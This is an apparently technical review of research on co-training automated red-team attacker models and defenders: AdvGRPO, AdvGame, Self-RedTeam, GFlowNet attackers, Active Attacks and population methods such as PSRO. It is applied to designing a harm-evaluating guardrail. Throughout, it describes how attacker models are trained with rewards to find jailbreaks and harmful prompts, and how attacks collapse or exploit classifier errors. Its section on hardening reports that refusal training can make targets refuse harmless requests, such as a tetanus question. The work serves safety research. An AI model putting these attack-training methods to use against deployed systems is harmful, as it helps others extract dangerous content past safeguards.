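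The head start is meant to stop the defender from dominating, which Bullwinkel and colleagues find happens when neither model has prior training in its role. Blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, so nearly every attack earns almost the same low reward and neither model has much to learn from. The original GAN had a similar problem early in training, when the discriminator could easily recognize every generated image. A guardrail could have it too if engineers paired a new hypothesis generator with an evaluator already trained on a large labelled dataset. The evaluator's error rate would be very low simply because the generator was poor.

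### Why more random wording did not help

During training, AdvGRPO's attacker comes to present almost every request in one of a few ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies based on token entropy, which measures how evenly a language model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Low entropy means the model nearly always continues in the same way.

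The entropy bonus rewards the attacker for spreading probability over more token choices in the first five tokens of a prompt. It takes effect only when entropy drops below a limit, and it grows when attacks are failing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), separates tokens whose updates would raise entropy from those whose updates would lower it, then rescales the updates so that the two groups' effects on entropy cancel out.

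They trained three attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks for each test request.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more diverse) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more diverse but lowered their success rate by about ten points. OPEFO had little to correct because the two groups of tokens were already nearly balanced. The researchers read the attacks and found that neither remedy had brought back substantially different strategies.

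Token entropy can rise without any new hypotheses. A generator that expresses one hypothesis in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, over whole outputs. A generator that proposes ten equally likely hypotheses, each in a single wording, has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so engineers who relied on entropy would choose the generator that had collapsed to one hypothesis.

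The defender in this test was a fixed model, GPT-4.1, so the narrowing of attacks did not depend on co-training. The test left out the untrained attacker, so it shows how the remedies compare but not how much training reduced diversity.

After co-training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of attacks on the defender fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench and from 23.7 to 1.7 percent on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the smaller drop on DAN's unfamiliar jailbreaks. They did not train a defender against an equally strong but more diverse attacker, so this explanation remains untested.

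### AdvGame and the reported instability of GRPO

Paulus and colleagues had tried GRPO in AdvGame and found it unstable, with defender rewards that fluctuated and then declined. Their preferred version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains each model on pairs of outputs where the judge prefers one over the other. The table gives the attack success rates for a defender built on Qwen2.5-7B.

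| AdvGame version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO, attacker kept fixed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO, no averaging of the models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

The GRPO version's poor results may come mainly from two features of its training rather than from GRPO itself. It relies on scores for single answers, and GRPO normally trains on output from the latest model rather than from an averaged one. The DPO version did about as badly when given either feature. Paulus and colleagues suspect single scores are easier for the models to exploit than comparisons. They also acknowledge that better tuning and reward design might improve GRPO.

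The disagreement with AdvGRPO is partly about what counts as stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their runs stable because the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, but this is little evidence about cycling or forgetting on harmful ones. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, attack success rates against their defender were 8.1 percent on HarmBench, 31.7 percent on WildJailbreak and 25.7 percent on DAN. Their defender did better than AdvGame's GRPO version on two of these tests and worse on the other. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different HarmBench results, 18.8 and 31.6 percent, for what should be the same original model.

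The averaging had the largest effect of all on WildJailbreak. In the full method, slowly changing copies of the models, whose weights are running averages of recent versions, write the training prompts and answers. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without this, a model can overfit to recent changes in its training data. The Dirac-GAN shows that averaging does not cure cycling by itself. If each player there responds to a running average of the other that catches up at rate k, the eigenvalues satisfy

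λ(λ + k) = ±i · k · f′(0)

With k = 1 and f′(0) = 0.5, the largest real part is about +0.14. The pair now spirals outwards instead of circling at a constant distance, because each player reacts to where the other used to be. So averaging may help AdvGame mainly by smoothing out random variation between updates.

Paulus and colleagues also give a reason to expect less cycling than in a GAN. If the defender could choose its answer to each prompt independently, the best answer to a prompt would not depend on how often the attacker wrote it. The defender would then have a fixed target, like the evaluator with a judge in the variant of the Dirac-GAN. Their proof shows that the game has a unique equilibrium. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of attack can change its answers to another. The argument also holds only if the prompt alone determines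 the right answer, which it doesn't when the attacker can write the same prompt from a harmful request and a harmless one.

### Self-RedTeam's more diverse attacks

Self-RedTeam is the main evidence that co-training can preserve diversity. Liu and colleagues compared it with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. A separate language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The lone attacker used the same tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 for the lone attacker and 4.6 for self-play. The self-play attacks were also 17.8 percent more diverse in meaning, and the gap persisted in training curves averaged over three runs.

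Co-training alone was not enough to keep attacks diverse, though. Both roles in Self-RedTeam write private reasoning before they answer, and when Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of the versions they compared. The attacker trained alone also had a shortcut, which was to change whether a request was harmful or harmless. As training went on, only about 60 percent of its prompts matched the original request in this respect, despite a reward for doing so. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore reflect how often each attacker made this change.

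Liu and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the judge will rate the defender's answer to every possible prompt as safe, provided that a plain refusal always earns a reward of zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to it, so the models would not be at equilibrium. But a collapsed attacker may never find that prompt, so the two models can stop changing without reaching the equilibrium. Similarly, when a guardrail's generator finds no plausible and harmful hypothesis, one may still exist.

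### Attack diversity retention

Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO measure diversity in different ways, and neither measure gives the share of the original diversity that survives training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, introduces one that does. An encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that attacks with similar content get similar numbers. For each request b, let d_b(u) be the average distance between pairs of attacks after u updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

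ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as spread out as they were before training, and a value of 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of that spread.

Tava trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters using GRPO and a small defender, Phi-4-mini, using DPO. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no bonus for novelty. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker received two updates and the defender one. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote a group of 16 prompts for each of 96 requests. At first, only about 4 percent of attacks succeeded, and 39 percent of the groups gave the attacker something to learn from. By the last three updates, these figures had risen to 40 and 89 percent.

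Three runs with different seeds ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In the same runs, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4 percent or less to 85, 58 and 77 percent. These rates come from tests against the original defender, so changes in the defender did not affect them.

The decline was uneven. ADR rose to 1.41 after one update in one run and to 1.66 after two updates in another, so researchers who stopped there could have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse. The runs also lost diversity in different ways. In one run, a single family accounted for 79 percent of successful attacks at the end. In another, four families each had between 17 and 32 percent, yet the spread had still shrunk by more than a third. The attacks within each family had probably become more alike, which can't be detected by counting families.

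ADR has limitations too. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. After matching for length, Tava obtained final values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which show a smaller but still clear loss. ADR also changes little when a rare family of attacks disappears. Suppose 1 percent of attacks belong to one family and the rest to another, with a distance of 0.1 between attacks in the same family and 0.3 between attacks in different families. Losing the rare family would lower ADR only to 0.96, but in a guardrail that family could contain the one hypothesis that matters.

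Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. The three runs also used the same 26 test requests, so they might not agree as closely on other requests.

### What happens when the defender stays fixed

The three runs in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) do not establish whether training the defender caused the attacks to become less diverse. The first setup trains the attacker and defender together, the second keeps the defender fixed, and the third trains both but has the attacker learn at half the usual rate. Each setup ran once, for 24 attacker updates. The success columns give the percentage of attacks that worked against the original defender.

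| Version | ADR after 12 | ADR after 24 | Success after 12 | Success after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker lost half its diversity within 12 updates even against a frozen defender, which suggests that the moving defender was not the main cause. By update 24 the co-trained attacker had lost about as much, and the remaining difference of 0.033 was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Halving the learning rate slowed both the loss of diversity and the gain in success, so it may only have postponed the problem.

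The timing is harder to interpret. If a learning defender kept the attacker moving by blocking whichever attack was currently winning, attacks similar to recent winners should have become less successful after each defender update. Tava found no clear sign of this. Chance may also have given the frozen version a head start. The two versions had the same settings for the first two updates, before the defender's first update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The frozen version's first two updates also moved its attacker unusually far from the original model. With one run per version, the six-update delay in crossing the 0.75 line could be partly luck. Even so, the frozen version's ADR at update 12 is well below those of all four runs with a learning defender, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.891.

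Several other measurements suggest that the reward caused the loss of diversity. Some attacks worked better than others in all three versions. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the batch written for the previous attacker update had succeeded. In Tava's earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 attacker updates, including the first. The reward therefore favoured a narrower set of attacks from the start, and the attacker learned from that set. In the batches for the last four attacker updates of co-training, between 83 and 88 percent of attacks started with the same four words.

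Tava also tested some more mundane explanations. Each attacker update used a random sample of at most 512 of the available attacks, but these samples were about as diverse as the full set. Very large updates could not be the main cause, because diversity also fell in the version with half the learning rate, which had none. Length again explained part of the decline, since adjusting for it raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14.

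No version changed the reward, so the evidence for the role of the success-only reward is indirect. Tava did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. In the earlier runs, a family's advantage among the winners hardly predicted whether its share would grow in the next round, though the link was stronger in the new runs. Both studies are preprints by a single author and rely on one judge and one encoder.

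There is stronger evidence that collapse can happen without an opponent that is also training than that the reward causes it. AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed against a fixed GPT-4.1, and so did Self-RedTeam's attacker when trained alone against a fixed defender. A direct test of the reward's role would add a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones, as Bullwinkel and colleagues propose, and check whether diversity improves at the same level of success. Another possibility is to restart the attacker from its original weights.

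### A defender that fits its latest attacks

Each defender update in Tava's follow-up used at most 64 successful attacks and trained the defender to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given to each one. From round 8 onwards, the defender correctly ranked all of the last 20 training pairs in each update. But 57 to 65 percent of the co-trained attacker's training attacks still succeeded in the last four iterations, compared with 51 to 67 percent against the frozen defender. By this measure, 12 rounds of training gave the defender almost no protection against the current attacker.

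This fits the description of overfitting to recent attacks, but the accuracy figure counts a pair as correct if the defender now favours the refusal over that particular answer more than the original model did, so the defender can meet this standard and still give a harmful answer. By the last two rounds, the average training loss was between 0.02 and 0.06. A loss of 0.04 means that the odds of the refusal against that exact answer had risen by a factor of about e³². If the harmful answer is 600 tokens long, making each token about 5 percent less likely would do this, and a slightly different harmful answer may remain as likely as before. Each update was also only about 12 small steps, so the defender may have had too little training to keep up, and a longer update might have produced a different result.

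Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner case of overfitting. They compared a 14-billion-parameter defender trained on a fixed set of attacks with one trained through self-play. The first quickly became almost perfect on its training data, but harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the self-play defender. On DAN, the rates were 12.2 and 4.0 percent. When both defenders also trained on ordinary conversations, the gap on WildJailbreak narrowed, with rates of 50.5 and 37.2 percent, and the gap on DAN disappeared.

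AdvGame also reports a benefit from training the attacker. The success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak was 16.6 percent for defenders trained against a fixed attacker and 8.5 percent when the attacker was trained too. An adapting attacker can therefore be useful even if its attacks narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues manage the risk of narrowing by keeping the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, since they expect further training only to fit the defender more closely to the attacker's narrow habits. Engineers training a harm evaluator could do the same, but they would still need tests from another source to find what that version misses.

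### Narrowing in a hypothesis generator

A harm evaluator outputs a probability, whereas a defender writes answers, so the evaluator's errors are easier to correct. A judge can supply the right number, and training can move the score straight towards it. The loophole in the refusal pairs, where the defender learns to avoid one exact text, does not arise for the evaluator. The results about attackers apply more directly to the hypothesis generator, because both are models that write text for a reward.

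In the hospital example, the products of plausibility and harm were 0.045 for live files, 0.00905 for old logs and 0.0045 for the patient database. If a GRPO generator proposes each hypothesis once, the advantages are +1.41, −0.58 and −0.83. Training therefore pushes the generator towards live files alone, whereas a perfectly trained GFlowNet would keep proposing all three.

The narrow generator does no damage in this one decision, because the guardrail needs only the hypothesis with the largest product, which is the live-files hypothesis. The evaluator is affected more, because it no longer receives the other two hypotheses and may lose its ability to score them. If an access record later makes the live-files hypothesis implausible, the generator also has to rediscover alternatives it has learned to avoid.

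Narrowing across decisions is more dangerous. ADR compares attacks on the same request, but Tava also measured the average distance between attacks on different requests, which fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 with the frozen defender. A hypothesis generator with this fault would propose live files as the danger for every action, even a payment or a change of medication, where the real danger is something else. Engineers could check for this fault by comparing the proposals for unrelated actions, which should have little in common.

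## Restarting the generator against a hardened target: Active Attacks

A GFlowNet attacker should keep more variety in its attacks than one trained with GRPO, because it learns to write prompts in proportion to their reward instead of favouring whichever kind succeeds most often. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim et al., 2024) was the first paper to train one against language models. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) found that such an attacker still settles on a few easy kinds of attack. The paper's remedy is to train the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, restart with a fresh attacker, and repeat.

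### Weighing harm against likelihood

Lee and colleagues give each prompt x the reward

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[log p(harmful | x, y)] ) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here y is the target's answer, p(harmful | x, y) is a classifier's probability that the answer is harmful, and E is an average over several answers. The second factor, p_ref(x), is the probability a reference language model assigns to the prompt. A smaller β gives the classifier more weight, and a smaller γ gives the reference model more weight. The training loss is the same as EB-GFN's.

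The reference model is included because classifiers are unreliable on strange text. Lee and colleagues warn that a much smaller β would probably lead the attacker to the classifier's spurious modes, which are implausible outputs that score as harmful. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stable-GFlowNet*, where they trained two GFlowNet attackers that differed only in their loss and counted the distinct successful attacks.

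| Reward | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with a floor on fluency | 67 | 108 |

When the classifier score was the only reward, both attackers ended up writing gibberish, which the classifier can score at 0.2 or 0.3. The fluency floor sets the reward to zero if the least likely words in a prompt are too improbable, and otherwise ignores likelihood.

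A hypothesis generator that ignores plausibility would go wrong in the same way. The table compares the live-files hypothesis for the hospital folder with the story that deleting the folder switches off the ventilators, whose plausibility of 0.0001 is an invented figure. It applies the formula with plausibility in place of p_ref and γ = 1.

| Hypothesis | Plausibility | Harm score | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.05 |
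|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live files | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.000000086 |
| Ventilators | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.000095 | 0.000036 |

A perfectly trained GFlowNet proposes live files about 470 times as often as ventilators when β = 1, but ventilators about 420 times as often as live files when β = 0.05. The weighting with β = 1 is the product used in the guardrail's own search. Lowering β and γ together keeps the hypotheses in the same order, but lowering β alone can change which one comes first. The search may then return a hypothesis with a smaller product than the true hypothesis has, and the proof of the harm bound fails.

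Setting a minimum plausibility, like the cut-off in the guardrail's bound for non-i.i.d. data, avoids this choice of weights. A minimum of 0.001 would remove the ventilator story and keep live files.

Reference likelihood is a poor substitute for plausibility, however, because it measures how ordinary the wording is. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts with nearly equal harm scores, yet the shortest has a likelihood factor more than 10²⁴ times that of either other prompt. This reward would push a hypothesis generator toward short, familiar hypotheses over longer ones that fit the evidence better.

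Lee and colleagues also found β hard to set. Across values from 0.01 to 1, their GFlowNet lost a lot of either diversity or success. They therefore added a second stage that trains the original model to imitate all the high-scoring prompts from the first stage, weighted equally. Against Gemma-2b, a small Google model with safety training, this raised the success rate from 12 to 85 percent and took less than 5 percent of the total training time. The second stage is a restart because it trains on the collected prompts without starting from the first-stage model.

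### One round of Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues restart the attacker several times and change the target between restarts:

1. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and a classifier scores the answers.
2. All prompts and scores go into the attacker's replay buffer. Prompts that score above a threshold also join a permanent collection.
3. The attacker trains on the buffer as a GFlowNet.
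4. After 1,000 training steps, the target writes a refusal to every prompt in the collection, under an instruction to refuse, and then trains on these prompts and refusals. This is the hardening.
5. The attacker goes back to its original weights, its buffer is empty again, and the next round begins against the hardened target.

The run lasts 5,000 attacker steps and hardens the target four times. At the end, a fresh attacker learns to imitate the entire collection, as in Lee and colleagues' second stage.

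The reward is p_ref(x) · exp(score/β), with β = 0.1. If hardening lowers the average score of an attack family from 0.9 to 0.1, the family's reward falls by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Suppose its reward was 1,000 times that of a second family before hardening. Even a perfect GFlowNet would have generated the second family only about once in 1,000 prompts. After hardening, the second family's reward is about three times that of the first.

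The restart matters because a trained attacker may rarely write attacks from the second family, however high their reward would now be. Suppose the original model writes one in every 100 prompts and the trained attacker one in every 10,000. With 128 new prompts per step, the original model would produce about 1,280 examples in 1,000 steps, and the trained attacker about 13. Emptying the buffer also makes sense, because its scores come from the old target and would keep rewarding attacks that no longer work.

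### Cross-attack and defence rates

The attacker in the main experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion. To compare methods, Yun and colleagues hardened a separate copy of each target for each method, using 1,024 of that method's prompts, then attacked every copy with every method's prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as a mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

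| Target | Active Attacks against GFlowNet-hardened copy | GFlowNet against copy hardened by Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.3 ± 25.5 | 0.07 ± 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 23.8 ± 7.2 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 26.2 ± 37.0 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 31.3 ± 19.4 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

In the first row, the plain GFlowNet succeeds in 0.07 percent of its attacks on a target hardened with Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeds in 31.28 percent of its attacks on a target hardened with the GFlowNet. The abstract of *Active Attacks* presents this difference as an improvement of more than 400 times. But neither figure is a baseline for the other, because the targets differ as well as the attackers, and the ratio is huge mainly because 0.07 is close to zero. The table supports the more modest claim that hardening a target with Active Attacks also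 blocks nearly all of the GFlowNet's attacks, whereas hardening it with the GFlowNet lets through roughly a quarter to a third of Active Attacks' attacks. That fraction is uncertain, since on Gemma-3 the standard deviation exceeds the mean.

The advantage of Active Attacks seems to come from the variety of its attacks rather than a higher success rate. Against the original, unhardened targets, its attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the plain GFlowNet's.

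The next table gives the share of attacks blocked, averaged over the four targets and six attack methods. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that rewards only success. PPO is a more elaborate method, used here with an added reward for prompts that differ from one another.

| Source of the hardening prompts | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 39.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% |
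| PPO with novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

These averages overstate how well every method performs. They include attacks from the same method that supplied the hardening prompts, and two of the six attack methods are so weak that the original targets already blocked 98 percent of their prompts. The classifier used to train the attackers also scored the results, so its mistakes count as successes in both training and evaluation.

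Yun and colleagues used the prompts that Active Attacks found against the smallest target to harden nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models then blocked between 97 and 99 percent of attacks. When hardened with the plain GFlowNet's prompts, they blocked between 56 and nearly 100 percent.

Hardening the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the GFlowNet, an increase of 5.8 percent. Restarting the generator added little time because Yun and colleagues divided the same number of attacker steps among the rounds.

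### Which part works, and do old weaknesses return?

Yun and colleagues also added Active Attacks to REINFORCE and PPO, and in both cases the attacks became harder to block. With a different classifier, Active Attacks still succeeded more often than the plain GFlowNet (87 against 82 percent) and produced more diverse attacks. A 3-billion-parameter attacker succeeded more often than the usual one (97 against 87 percent), but its prompts were somewhat less varied.

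None of these experiments separates the effect of restarting the attacker from the effect of hardening the target. They don't include a run where the target is hardened but the old attacker is kept, or one where the attacker is restarted against an unchanged target. Without those runs, we can't tell how much of the benefit a guardrail would get from restarts alone.

The diversity of attacks rose each round and levelled off after about five. Yun and colleagues measured it partly by sorting attacks into the classifier's 11 harm categories, because they found that prompts with diverse text embeddings could still all belong to one category. In the examples from the smallest target, Active Attacks covered six of the 11 categories, while each of the other reinforcement learning methods covered only one. The target may have had no weaknesses in the other five categories, or the attacker may have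 missed them.

The experiments also do not test whether earlier weaknesses return, which would require attacking each new target with prompts from every earlier round. Indirect evidence suggests that most of these weaknesses were probably closed at the end. Each hardening replays the whole collection, and the copies hardened with the final attacker's prompts blocked at least 99 percent of the output from that attacker, which had learned from all rounds. However, a weakness could have reopened between rounds, and a rare family of prompts could still succeed even when 99 percent are blocked on average.

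A target that trains only on refusals may also learn to refuse too much. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks don't measure how often a model turns down harmless requests. One of the listed "attacks" is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the classifier counts as specialized advice. Hardening on such examples teaches the target to refuse harmless questions.

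### Hardening a harm evaluator

A chatbot can refuse every attack, so its developers can safely lower the reward for any family of real attacks, but a harm evaluator has to keep giving real dangers a high score. Suppose the generator finds the live-files hypothesis, and engineers train the evaluator to score it at 0.05 instead of 0.5 so that the generator will look elsewhere. The guardrail would then allow the deletion, which is the same error that forgetting causes.

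Lowering the reward is right for false alarms such as the ventilator story, but the engineers should correct the plausibility and leave the harm score alone.

Whether Active Attacks works here depends on which of the two rewards in the co-training loop the generator receives. It fits well if the reward is plausibility times the gap between the evaluator's score and the judge's. Suppose the evaluator scores live files at 0.05 and the judge scores them at 0.5. With a plausibility of 0.09, the generator receives 0.09 × 0.45, or about 0.04. Training then raises the evaluator's score to 0.5, which reduces the reward to zero while the danger keeps its high score. A fresh generator can now look for other errors.

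If the reward is plausibility times the harm score, correcting the evaluator does not push the generator toward new hypotheses. Hypotheses about live files still receive a reward of 0.045 in every round, so each new generator is likely to find them first. Engineers then need a way to lower the generator's reward for known hypotheses without changing the scores that the guardrail uses.

### Novelty rewards and records of what has been found

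The simplest option is to add a bonus for hypotheses unlike earlier ones, but the bonus can outweigh the original reward. Suppose any new hypothesis gets an extra 0.01. The patient-database hypothesis, with a product of 0.0045, then gets 0.0145, and an absurd hypothesis with a product near zero gets about 0.01. If there are 1,000 absurd hypotheses, a GFlowNet draws one of them more than 99 percent of the time. Multiplying the product by a novelty factor between 0 and 1 is safer because absurd hypotheses still get almost no reward.

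Novelty rewards have had poor or mixed results in tests on language-model attackers. Lee and colleagues' version of PPO with a novelty reward never produced a prompt that scored above 0.2 against either of two safety-trained targets. In Kwon and colleagues' 2026 comparison, plain PPO found three distinct attacks in 1,024 attempts. Adding a novelty reward raised this to four, a difference within the variation between runs, while the success rate fell from 92 to 37 percent. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward sometimes improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, but also made training less stable and that some runs collapsed. None of these experiments added such a reward to a GFlowNet.

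Another option is to keep a record of the families already found. Rainbow Teaming (2024) fills a grid of attack styles and topics, using a language model to rewrite the attacks it has stored. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison it found 33 distinct attacks, more than PPO or a standard GFlowNet, which found 18. But 83 percent of the attacks from their own GFlowNet still worked against a target hardened on Rainbow Teaming's prompts. Kwon and colleagues point out that Rainbow Teaming cannot go beyond the styles and topics in its grid. A guardrail's record would need room for families that nobody had anticipated. The guardrail could also check every recorded hypothesis against each new action, whether or not the current generator proposed it.

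### Subtracting what earlier generators cover

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, keep the record in the generators themselves. They train one GFlowNet, freeze it, and train the next on the reward that the first has not covered:

R_new(x) = R(x) − Z · P(x)

This form applies to text written from left to right, where P(x) is the first generator's probability of writing x and Z is its estimate of the total reward it covers. Suppose the first generator has collapsed onto live files, so that P = 1 for live files and Z = 0.045. The remaining reward is 0 for live files, 0.00905 for old logs and 0.0045 for the database. The second generator therefore proposes old logs two thirds of the time and the database one third, and its Z is 0.01355.

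To draw a hypothesis, the system picks a generator with probability proportional to its Z. It picks the first generator in 77 percent of draws and the second in 23 percent, which gives the same mixture of hypotheses as a single perfect GFlowNet. If the earlier generators already cover all the reward, training pushes the new generator's Z to zero, so an unnecessary generator does no harm in theory.

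In one test, GFlowNets moved across a grid where the reward lay on two rings. A single GFlowNet covered the inner ring but missed the outer one. Adding a second reduced the average error from 0.0017 to 0.00026, and adding a third made no clear difference.

A test on antimicrobial peptides gave less consistent results. In the noisiest setting, a single GFlowNet found about 5,000 distinct high-scoring peptides, and two trained with the subtraction above found about 60,000. Two trained with another version of the loss, which adds their estimates and compares the sum with the full reward, found only 163. Results also varied widely between runs, so describing the gain as consistent in all conditions overstates it.

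The subtraction assumes a fixed reward, but the reward changes during co-training. If a judge lowers the harm score for live files from 0.5 to 0.05, the product falls to 0.0045 while the frozen generator still accounts for 0.045. The remaining reward is then negative, and no new generator can cancel the excess. Engineers could freeze the evaluator while they train a series of generators, update it on everything the series found, and then begin a new series. Training each new generator also requires querying all the earlier ones, so a long series takes a lot of compute.

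## Training against a population of opponents: from the hall of fame to the AlphaStar league

Boosted GFlowNets use their frozen generators to decide where the next one should search. Engineers could also keep old generators as opponents for the evaluator, so that it has to handle attacks from all of them, not just the latest. This resembles replay, except that a saved generator can propose new hypotheses about actions it has never seen instead of only repeating stored ones. The idea comes from game theory, and its best-known large-scale use is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the computer game StarCraft II. A much smaller game shows which kinds of cycling this method can stop.

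### A game with three attack families

Suppose the generator can attack with one of three families of hypotheses about the hospital folder: live files, links to other folders, and file permissions. The evaluator can guard against only one family at a time, and an attack from either of the other two succeeds.

If each side trains only against the other's latest version, they never settle. When the evaluator guards against live files, the generator switches to links. When the evaluator guards against links, the generator moves on to permissions and later returns to live files. The Dirac-GAN cycles in the same way, but in small steps instead of jumps. The generator's success rate is 0 percent just after each evaluator update and 100 percent just after each generator update.

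The game does have an equilibrium, in which both sides choose a family at random with equal probability and neither can do better by changing its choices. Whichever family the generator picks, the evaluator is guarding against it one time in three, so two thirds of attacks succeed. Training against a population can bring the two models to this equilibrium, but an evaluator that misses so many attacks is of little use as a guardrail.

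If the evaluator can guard against all three families at once, the cycle disappears. Once it has learned all three, no attack succeeds, so the generator gains nothing by switching.

Forgetting can bring the cycle back even when the evaluator has enough capacity. Suppose each round of training on one family halves the evaluator's detection rate for the other two, and the generator always picks the family with the lowest rate. After a few rounds, the evaluator detects 100 percent of attacks from the family it just trained on, 50 percent from the previous one and 25 percent from the one before that. The generator's next attack therefore has a 75 percent chance of succeeding.

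The two cycles look similar during training but need different remedies. Engineers could tell them apart by training a new evaluator on an equal mixture of all three families. If it learns all three, the cycle came from forgetting, and training against old opponents should help. If it can't, training against old opponents will at best lead to the random mixture, and the evaluator probably needs a larger network.

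### Fictitious play and the double oracle

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to the average of its opponent's past moves. If the generator has used live files in 12 of 30 rounds, links in 10 and permissions in 8, the evaluator guards against live files next. The generator attacks whichever family the evaluator has guarded least often.

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of each side's choices approaches an equilibrium, but the latest choice need not. In round 1,000, the evaluator is still guarding against a single family, and the generator could beat it every time if it knew which one. To get the benefit of the average, engineers would have to keep the saved versions and pick one at random for each decision.

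*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the double oracle method, which keeps a list of options for each side and expands it in a loop. Each round, the method finds the equilibrium of the small game that uses only the listed options, then searches all possible options for each side's best response to that equilibrium and adds it to that side's list. When neither side has a better response, the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

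The table shows the method step by step in the three-family game, assuming that both sides start with live files and that ties go to an option already on the list.

| Step | Generator's options | Evaluator's options | Success rate at equilibrium | Option added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live files | Live files | 0 | Generator: links |
| 2 | Live files, links | Live files | 1 | Evaluator: links |
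| 3 | Live files, links | Live files, links | 1/2 | Generator: permissions |
| 4 | All three | Live files, links | 1 | Evaluator: permissions |
| 5 | All three | All three | 2/3 | None |

The success rate rises and falls during training, so a rise does not mean that something has gone wrong. The method also had to list every option before it could stop. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this is the worst case and give rock-paper-scissors as an example. If the evaluator could also guard against all three families at once, it would add that option at step 3, and no attack would succeed after that.

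### Policy-space response oracles

A neural network has far too many possible settings to search for an exact best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduce, uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a trained network. The method works as follows:

1. Start each player with one policy that acts at random.
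2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a meta-strategy for each player, meaning a probability for each of its saved policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. The opponents' weights stay fixed during this training.
5. Save the new policies, play the matches missing from the table, and return to step 3.

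Freezing the opponents in step 4 gives the learner a stationary target. Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the meta-strategy:

| Method | Opponents during training |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent that is currently learning |
| Iterated best response | The latest saved opponent |
| Fictitious play | All saved opponents, equally often |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of saved opponents |

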